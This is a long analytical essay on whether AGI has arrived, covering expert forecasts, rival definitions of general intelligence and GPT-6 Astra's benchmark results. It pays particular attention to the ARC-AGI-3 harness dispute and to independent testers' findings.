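Suppose an AI agent spends three days preparing a company's accounts. It writes a program to match invoices with payments, asks the finance director about two odd transactions, and has forgotten everything by the next quarter. Forrester would probably consider the agent competent AGI, but the agent would not meet any part of Gartner's definition. The two firms could agree about everything the agent did and still disagree about whether AGI exists. The agent would still be narrow AI, because accounting is only one kind of work.

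Forrester makes the mistake of lowering the standard for AGI until a system no longer has to be general. It criticises others for the opposite mistake, raising the standard until AGI means superintelligence, and Aron's benchmark is a good example of that. Forrester also has a commercial interest in its verdict. It tells readers that the arrival of AGI should change their plans, then invites clients to book a session with its analysts.

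### How likely is "never"?

The best recent estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026, about four months before Astra came out.

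The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. This definition is stricter than one requiring the abilities of a typical person, but unlike Gartner's, it leaves out physical work.

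The institute asked how likely it is that most of the panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The probabilities for each date are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so we have to multiply them by the 80% chance that it does. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

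| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate questions, and the expert with the median answer to one may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are 19%, 40% and 18%, so the median is 19%, but multiplying the two medians gives 40%. In this example, the expert most confident that AGI will arrive also expects it latest. If more confident experts instead expect AGI sooner, which seems more likely, multiplying the medians gives the right answer.

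It is tempting to read the remaining 20% as the chance that AGI will never exist, but it covers much more than that:

- AGI might arrive in 2130.
- A machine might meet every condition except the one about cost.
- It might outperform most professionals in every occupation but one.
- Governments might ban its development, or a war might stop it.
- AGI might exist without most of the panel agreeing that it does.

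The last possibility matters because the question is about the panelists' opinions. The panel is due to run for only three years, so a vote in 2099 is hypothetical. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics pointed out an error involving a question on which panelists predicted the panel's views.

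The 20% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the probability of "never" than to an estimate of it. If AGI never exists, it will not exist before 2100, so the median expert should give "never" a probability of at most about 20%, unless she expects the panel to announce AGI by mistake. The probability that AGI is impossible should be lower still, since people might be able to build it and choose not to.

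The panel's answers support Gartner's view that AGI is more than ten years away much better than they support "never". The median expert would probably agree with that timing, at least on this definition, because they give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

She may be too cautious about the near future. The institute also asked about a measure by METR, which tests how long a software task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the predicted increase with more than seven months left. Gartner suggests looking for this kind of surprise as a sign that AGI is imminent. But METR's measure covers only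 software, whereas the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

People who think AGI is unlikely often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Twenty-four experienced researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

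In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling up means using the same kinds of methods with more computing power and data. The question was not about whether AGI is possible or when it will arrive. Hassabis could expect AGI within three years and still answer "unlikely" without contradiction, if he thinks researchers must first invent a new way for models to keep learning.

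News reports sometimes left out this condition. The headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) says that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal", though the article adds that they meant with existing technology. In a separate survey question about goals, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is both possible and dangerous could easily share that preference.

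The result is still evidence against the view that AGI requires only larger computers. But it dates from before March 2025, and what would now count as a "current approach" is unclear. If developers gave an LLM lasting memory and a way to learn from its work, some respondents would call that a scaled-up LLM and others a new invention.

### Dates that keep moving

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, gives much earlier dates than the expert panel. In late July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These forecasts also came before Astra.

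Part of the difference comes from how the questions define AGI. On Metaculus, a system has to meet a list of specific thresholds, which is easier than outperforming most professionals in every non-physical occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that forecasts based on such thresholds went from putting AGI about 50 years away to about five years away by 2025, even when the thresholds included robotics.

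The review also describes a large survey of AI researchers whose answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. In 2023, the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Some gap makes sense because employers take time to adopt new technology, and people might prefer a human for certain jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of priests, but also suggests that the respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions. It adds that being good at AI research does not make someone good at forecasting AI progress.

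Sarma and colleagues find that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They treat this agreement as a meaningful signal, though the methods are not fully independent, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same product launches. Gartner cites an expected date that keeps receding as one sign that AGI is the wrong goal, and the earlier forecasts count against that sign.

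Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts that have already come true or failed, so nobody can check how well calibrated these groups are on AGI, meaning whether events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A few predictions with early dates are becoming testable. Gartner lists predictions of 2025 from Altman and 2029 from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and 2025 ended without OpenAI declaring AGI. A prediction of "never" is harder to test, because no number of years without AGI could confirm it, although building AGI would disprove it.

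## How the answer depends on the definition

Forecasts of AGI can shift by decades when the wording of the question changes, and wording matters just as much when people judge an existing machine. Most of the debate relies on one of four definitions. Shane Legg, who helped revive the term AGI and later co-founded DeepMind, co-wrote two of them.

### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Legg and Hutter's measure of how well an agent achieves goals across environments has an exact formula:

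Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- Υ(*π*) is the intelligence of the agent *π*.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a guessing game or a simulated city. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
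- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra digit.

An environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-digit program about one in a million. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because, according to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. An unweighted average would therefore give a genius the same score as random guessing.

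Fletcher and Khan find this definition attractive because it does not require a machine to resemble a human. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *K* also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that choosing a suitable language can bring any computable agent close to the maximum score. The formula also has no passing score. It makes the idea of general intelligence precise but does not determine whether a particular machine has it.

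### DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (whether they are narrow or general). Depth has five levels above "No AI".

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
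| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of AGI levels. To qualify for a level, a general system has to reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and thought no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what many people had meant by AGI. Someone who uses this scale can therefore say that AGI exists in one sense and not in another.

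Fletcher and Khan object that the scale doesn't specify which tasks count or how to sample them. DeepMind has since tried to fill this gap. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who again include Legg, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose comparing AI systems with people on each. Many of the tests this requires do not exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

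### OpenAI's economic standard

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

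Whether a machine passes a test of this kind depends on the economy as well as the machine. In a country where most work was farming, a robot that could only farm would have met the Charter's standard. The standard can also become harder to meet as machines improve. When machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls and people move to other work, so the tasks that machines have mastered may become a smaller share of economically valuable work.

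### A score over ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that has at least the same range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as skilled at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Ten domains are worth up to 10 points each, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

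| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores Hendrycks and colleagues give on their website also stop at GPT-5, so they don't show how Astra would do.

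*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* notes as a strength of this approach that the ten domains existed before the dispute about AI, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a favoured system is bad at. It also points out that a system could cover all ten domains and still not cope with new conditions, and that the tests and weights for machines were chosen recently, even though the psychological theory is older.

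One such choice is whether to allow outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long context windows and search tools as "contortions" that hide weak memory. They argue that a long context window is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. If so, testers should give the machine such a task and see whether it fails. A machine that succeeded by keeping good notes would have made up for its weak memory.

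### One machine, several verdicts

A machine could score 100% in eight of the ten domains and 1% in the other two, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Its average would be (8 × 100 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 80.2%, but its minimum would be 1%. If the pass mark is 75%, the machine would count as AGI by the average but fall far short by the minimum.

The disagreement disappears at a pass mark of 100%, because an average can reach 100% only if every domain does. Hendrycks and colleagues set the mark there, so the machine fails their test. But people who talk about "almost all" cognitive tasks have a lower mark in mind, and then the result depends heavily on how the scores are combined.

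Whether the machine meets the economic definition depends on more than its abilities. Suppose the work it can do, which requires neither lasting memory nor sight, earns 40% of all wages. It fails the definition because it cannot do most economically valuable work. If firms then reorganise to supply it with written records and descriptions of images, and the share rises to 60%, the same machine meets the definition.

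| Test | Result | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Average, pass mark 75% | 80.2% | Yes |
| Minimum, pass mark 75% | 1% | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' total, pass mark 100% | 80.2% | No |
| Most paid work, before firms reorganise | 40% of wages | No |
| Most paid work, after firms reorganise | 60% of wages | Yes |
| DeepMind's levels | Expert at most tasks, but barely retains new skills | Unclear |
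| Legg and Hutter's sum | Nobody can calculate it | No pass mark |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a plain average is too generous because it lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i* and *n* is the number of domains. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more, and in the limit only the weakest counts. The imaginary machine gets 80% at *p* = 1, about 40% as *p* approaches 0, and about 5% at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This cuts GPT-5 from 58%, its total in an earlier set of scores, to 24%.

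The exact figure means little, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should make its result zero whenever *p* is 0 or less. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working, so his result of 16% at *p* = 0 depends on the number he chose. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, but this may be a coincidence, since percentages on different tests have no common unit.

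His complaint about averages is still a good one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Using the minimum score instead gives too much weight to a single weakness. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would have scored close to zero in two domains, yet she earned a university degree and wrote several books, so a test based on the minimum would wrongly deny her general intelligence. She could take in through touch much of what other people see and hear, whereas someone who cannot retain anything new has no such substitute. A sensible test would therefore treat memory and reasoning as more essential than any one sense, which neither an equally weighted average nor a minimum does.

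### Which human?

All these definitions except Legg and Hutter's compare the machine with people, but they differ in which people. Chen and colleagues compare it with one person. DeepMind's scale uses adults who already have the relevant skill, so it would compare a machine's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. OpenAI's Charter refers only to "humans", but specialists do most paid work, so in practice the machine is compared with a different specialist for each job.

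Suppose a machine matches the median professional in 100 occupations, from tax law to radiology. It has far more breadth than any one person, since nobody has trained for 100 occupations, and it equals a composite of typical professionals. But it falls short of the best expert in all 100 fields. The phrase "almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do" leaves the standard unclear, because it could mean the tasks within one person's abilities or every task that at least one person can do.

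Hendrycks and colleagues say their standard is the abilities of one well-educated person, not a composite of many people. But they add that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on their list of abilities, which a college degree does not guarantee. The list includes calculus, mental rotation of shapes and musical judgement. Many well-educated adults would score below 100%, so the standard describes an unusually accomplished person.

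A single person seems the right comparison for deciding whether a machine has human-like intelligence, provided we count what that person could learn as well as what they know. A composite of many people's skills is better for deciding whether machines could replace a workforce, since an employer can hire both a lawyer and a radiologist. Requiring a machine to match the best expert in every field is too strict for either purpose, because no human or ordinary workforce meets that standard.

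The answer also depends on whether people are allowed to use tools. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explaining that most people can't either. Most people could work out the product and write down the number if they had a pencil. A fair comparison should allow tools for both the person and the AI, or for neither.

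### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun rejects the human comparison for another reason. In a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that "there is no such thing as AGI" because human intelligence is "nowhere near general". He thinks people believe their intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the tasks they can't do.

LeCun's example is the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibres. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that connected the fibres in a random but fixed order, all the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

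Yampolskiy defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans don't meet this definition, because by 2020 narrow AI programs could recover passwords from the sound of typing and estimate a face from DNA, and no unaided person could learn to do either. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

LeCun and Yampolskiy are right that human abilities are a small part of all possible abilities. But if general intelligence requires all of them, the standard is probably too high for any machine as well. Many image-recognition networks, like people, assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, so scrambled pictures would handicap them too. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this point to learning methods in general. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape them by choosing among many algorithms, but a program that chooses among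 algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems still apply.

The dispute is mostly about the name. LeCun accepts that human-level AI may be possible, and a machine that could do almost everything people can do would matter just as much if we called it "human-level AI" instead of "AGI".

### Is AGI relative?

In January 2026, a paper went further and argued that claims about AGI have no truth value until someone specifies the tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the claim as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*). *A* is the machine, *T* is a family of tasks, Π measures performance and *B* is a budget of computing power, time and other resources. Here *μ* is the mix of tasks, meaning the probability with which each one comes up. The machine has to satisfy nine axioms:

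- **Breadth:** it succeeds at a large enough share of the tasks.
- **Adaptivity:** it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- **Transfer:** experience of earlier tasks improves its performance on new ones.
- **Compositionality:** if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosion in cost.
- **Robustness:** small changes to a task rarely make it do much worse.
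- **Autonomy:** it can pursue a high-level goal without reprogramming.
- **Tool use:** it does better with tools than without them.
- **Calibration:** its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Constraint adherence:** it rarely breaks the rules that come with a task.

The breadth axiom, for example, requires

Pr[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*] ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *τ* is a task drawn from the mix, *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the share of tasks the machine may fail. Some of the axioms are debatable. A machine that did every task perfectly without tools could not do better with them, so it would break the tool-use axiom and would not be AGI.

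The relativity theorem states that a machine can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. This follows because one mix could contain only a task the machine can do, and another only a task it fails. The theorem is correct, but the same is true of people. A surgeon is competent in an operating theatre and useless on a fishing boat, and her competence at surgery is still a fact. Likewise, once someone has specified the mix, whether a machine meets the axioms is a fact. The theorem is a fair criticism of Brockman and Huang, who named no tasks. Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" if they leave the tasks unspecified, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a detailed definition, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

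Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a machine from counting as AGI. The proof does not show this, because it requires a change larger than *δ*, the share of tasks the machine may fail. For example, if a machine may fail 10% of tasks and never fails on the original mix, it stays within the limit when 9% of the probability moves to tasks it can't do.

#### What the undecidability result leaves open

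One of Majumdar's theorems is that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can take a description of any machine and always determine correctly whether that machine is AGI. It relies on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties that concern what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

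The proof does not show that AGI is impossible. It assumes that at least one possible machine is AGI, since otherwise a program that always answered "no" would be right every time.

It also doesn't show that nobody can verify a particular machine. No program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Certainty may also be unnecessary. If an examiner draws 1,000 tasks at random from the mix and the machine succeeds at 990, she has very strong evidence that it would succeed at more than 95% of all the tasks in the mix.

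Rice's theorem also probably does not apply here, because it concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's machines must stay within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle run the machine on each one until it finishes or uses up the budget. Majumdar's conclusion that a machine cannot safely improve itself by checking its own generality has the same weakness. Even if the theorem did apply, a machine could improve by testing changes without ever certifying that it is AGI.

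### A general factor in AI models

Psychologists have a statistical definition of "general intelligence" that does not require a list of essential abilities. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for such a factor in AI, treating 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Many scores were missing, but eight benchmarks had enough data to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores.

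Part of this arises only because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. It was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes the fall between these periods to companies building more specialised models, and concludes that AI is developing towards many different abilities rather than AGI.

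That conclusion is too strong for the data. Only seven models had complete results in each of the two periods, and Krakauer calls his findings provisional. The correlations may also come from shared training data rather than a shared ability. More importantly, a general factor measures whether scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. A group of very weak models could have a strong general factor. If every model did every task perfectly, there would be no general factor because the scores wouldn't vary, yet all the models might be AGI.

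The study is more useful as evidence that "general" means something when applied to machines, because a model's score on a science test helps predict its score on a coding test. But the factor describes a group of models, so it does not show whether Astra or any other single model is AGI.

### Beauty, horsepower and health

Gartner's 2024 research note likens intelligence to beauty, not horsepower, because Gartner considers intelligence inseparable from its historical, cultural and social context. Gartner also warns that people who adopt a narrow technical definition may start to understand themselves in terms of what AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe overall intelligence as the "horsepower" of a mind.

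Horsepower is a less natural property than Gartner's contrast suggests. Horses differ in strength, so in the eighteenth century James Watt had to pick a figure, 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, to compare his steam engines with them. People who compare AI with human intelligence face a similar problem because humans differ too. Once engineers had agreed on Watt's figure, an engine's horsepower was a matter of fact. Intelligence is harder to treat this way because it has many dimensions, and people with different purposes will weight them differently. They should still try to measure it, and should state the weights they use.

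A word can also be useful without an exact definition. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they agree that dogs are alive and stones are not. Health has no sharp boundary either, and it depends partly on what a person needs to do. Someone fit enough for office work may not be fit enough to fly a fighter jet, but doctors can still tell that a patient with pneumonia is ill. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could learn and do any job as well as the people now doing it clearly would be.

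This reply protects the concept but leaves the hard cases undecided. A virus has genes and evolves, but cannot reproduce without a host cell. A biologist who knows this would learn nothing more about the virus by calling it alive. Similarly, if today's best models are borderline cases of AGI, a description of what they can and cannot do will be more informative than a yes or no.

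## How GPT-6 Astra did on tests of general ability

OpenAI and several independent groups have tested GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman and Huang were talking about when they said AGI had arrived. Astra did best on tests with fixed rules or easily checked answers. Its results on office work are mixed, and there is little evidence about how well it does open-ended research.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

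ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by making moves and seeing what changes. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning how to reach them.

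The score depends on which levels a player finishes and how few actions it needs. A program could get through some levels by trying one move after another, but it would need far more actions than someone who understood the game. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

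When the benchmark was new, even the top models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but now finds that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

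ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. If that is right, even Astra's lower score is better than an average person's. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI gave its estimate alongside scores on the public games, while Astra's two scores come from a set that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

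### Why Astra has two scores

An LLM plays these games through a long series of requests. In each request, the harness sends the model the state of the game and some record of what has happened so far. The model reasons privately and then replies with a move.

ARC Prize's standard harness does not keep this private reasoning, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. It is like playing an unfamiliar board game where you forget your thinking after every turn and have only your notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, saves the private reasoning and makes it available for the next move. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that it fits into the context window.

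ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so part of the gain may come from compaction. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness.

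OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI turned on saved reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% while producing a sixth as much text. OpenAI explains that without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to work out the game again before every move. The official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

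### Is the second harness a fair test?

The best argument for the Provider Adapter is that it lets Astra remember its earlier reasoning, as ARC Prize's human players could remember theirs. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT, so the standard harness tests Astra under conditions that few users will encounter. Saved reasoning and compaction are general features that give Astra no hints about how to win the games.

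ARC Prize also has a good argument for its standard harness. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it choose what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. Writing useful notes is a cognitive skill, which nurses use at the end of a shift to record what the next nurse will need. Astra is evidently much worse at playing from its own notes than with its memory intact. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter saves, so they cannot check what Astra carries from one move to the next.

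The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

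Custom harnesses can help other models just as much. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30.2% when it ran in a harness built by Nvidia, where it cleared every level. If clearing the test with a helpful harness made a model AGI, Opus 5 would qualify as much as Astra.

The Provider Adapter seems fair for judging whether AGI exists, because software that manages a model's memory can count as part of the machine. The test would be unfair if people had written game strategies into that software. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. For the maze game, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. This is impressive, but ARC Prize's human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so those runs cannot show that Astra is better than people under the same conditions.

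### What a full score shows

ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few jobs are like that. A shop manager who cuts a price cannot replay the week with a different price, and may never learn whether the cut was a good idea.

ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched the test that a full score would not be proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzle games covers only a small part of that. Critics might suspect ARC Prize of changing its standard after a machine had met it, because Semafor's report on the launch said that the test would warn people when true AGI arrived. But François Chollet, who co-created the benchmark, claimed only that a rapid rise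 in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

Toby Walsh told ACS that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts and its fluid intelligence, meaning its ability to reason about new problems. These are among the abilities sceptics have most often said LLMs lack, so Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only repeat what they have seen. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra can remember a project for six months.

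### OpenAI's other results

OpenAI published many other scores when it released Astra. The table gives those most relevant to general ability, as listed by the AGI Society and Business Standard.

| Test | What it measures | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems with answers that can be checked | 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions from many subjects | 57.2% |
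| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes with several steps | 41.4% |

Astra is far better at mathematics than at the other tasks. A person who could solve almost every problem on FrontierMath would probably find it easy to move information between a spreadsheet and an invoicing program, but Astra scored well under half on AutomationBench. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that AI will be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

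OSWorld gives partial credit, so Astra's score of 72.6% does not mean that it completed 72.6% of the tasks. An agent that did 70% of every task and then got stuck would score about 70% without finishing any. It is reasonable to compare Astra's score with Sol's 65.7% on the same test, but not with scores from tests that count only finished work. Astra also took less time, about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75.

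OpenAI changed some of its figures after publishing them. Fortune compared saved copies of the launch page and found five altered results, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

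Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra omits the number of questions in its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave the more innocent explanation that models, harnesses and grading are often still changing in the hours before a launch. The changes show that small differences between OpenAI's figures and a competitor's mean very little, though they don't show that OpenAI cheated.

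### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found much less improvement than OpenAI did. Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the same as Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. On an index of coding ability, Astra scored 67, three points below Fable 5.1 and the same as two other Claude models.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced this version of the Intelligence Index with version 4.2, according to The Next Web. The new version has harder tasks and more private questions, which are meant to make the scores harder to game.

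Astra's results on paid work are the most relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA benchmark compares models on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science reports that Astra did significantly worse than Sol on it, and The Next Web puts the gap at roughly 80 Elo points. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. With a gap of 80 points, judges would be expected to prefer Sol's work in about 1 / (1 + 10^(−80/400)) = 61% of comparisons, even though Astra is newer and more expensive.

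Astra did better than Sol on a separate test of long knowledge-work projects, by a similar margin. It did worse than Sol on customer support for banks, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about very long documents. OpenAI itself published no result for Astra on GDPval, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. The omission is notable because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

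Astra hallucinated less than Sol on both Artificial Analysis's test, where the rate fell from 92% to 51%, and OpenAI's, where it fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The two tests evidently measure different things, so neither 51% nor 4.2% should be taken as the chance that any given answer is false.

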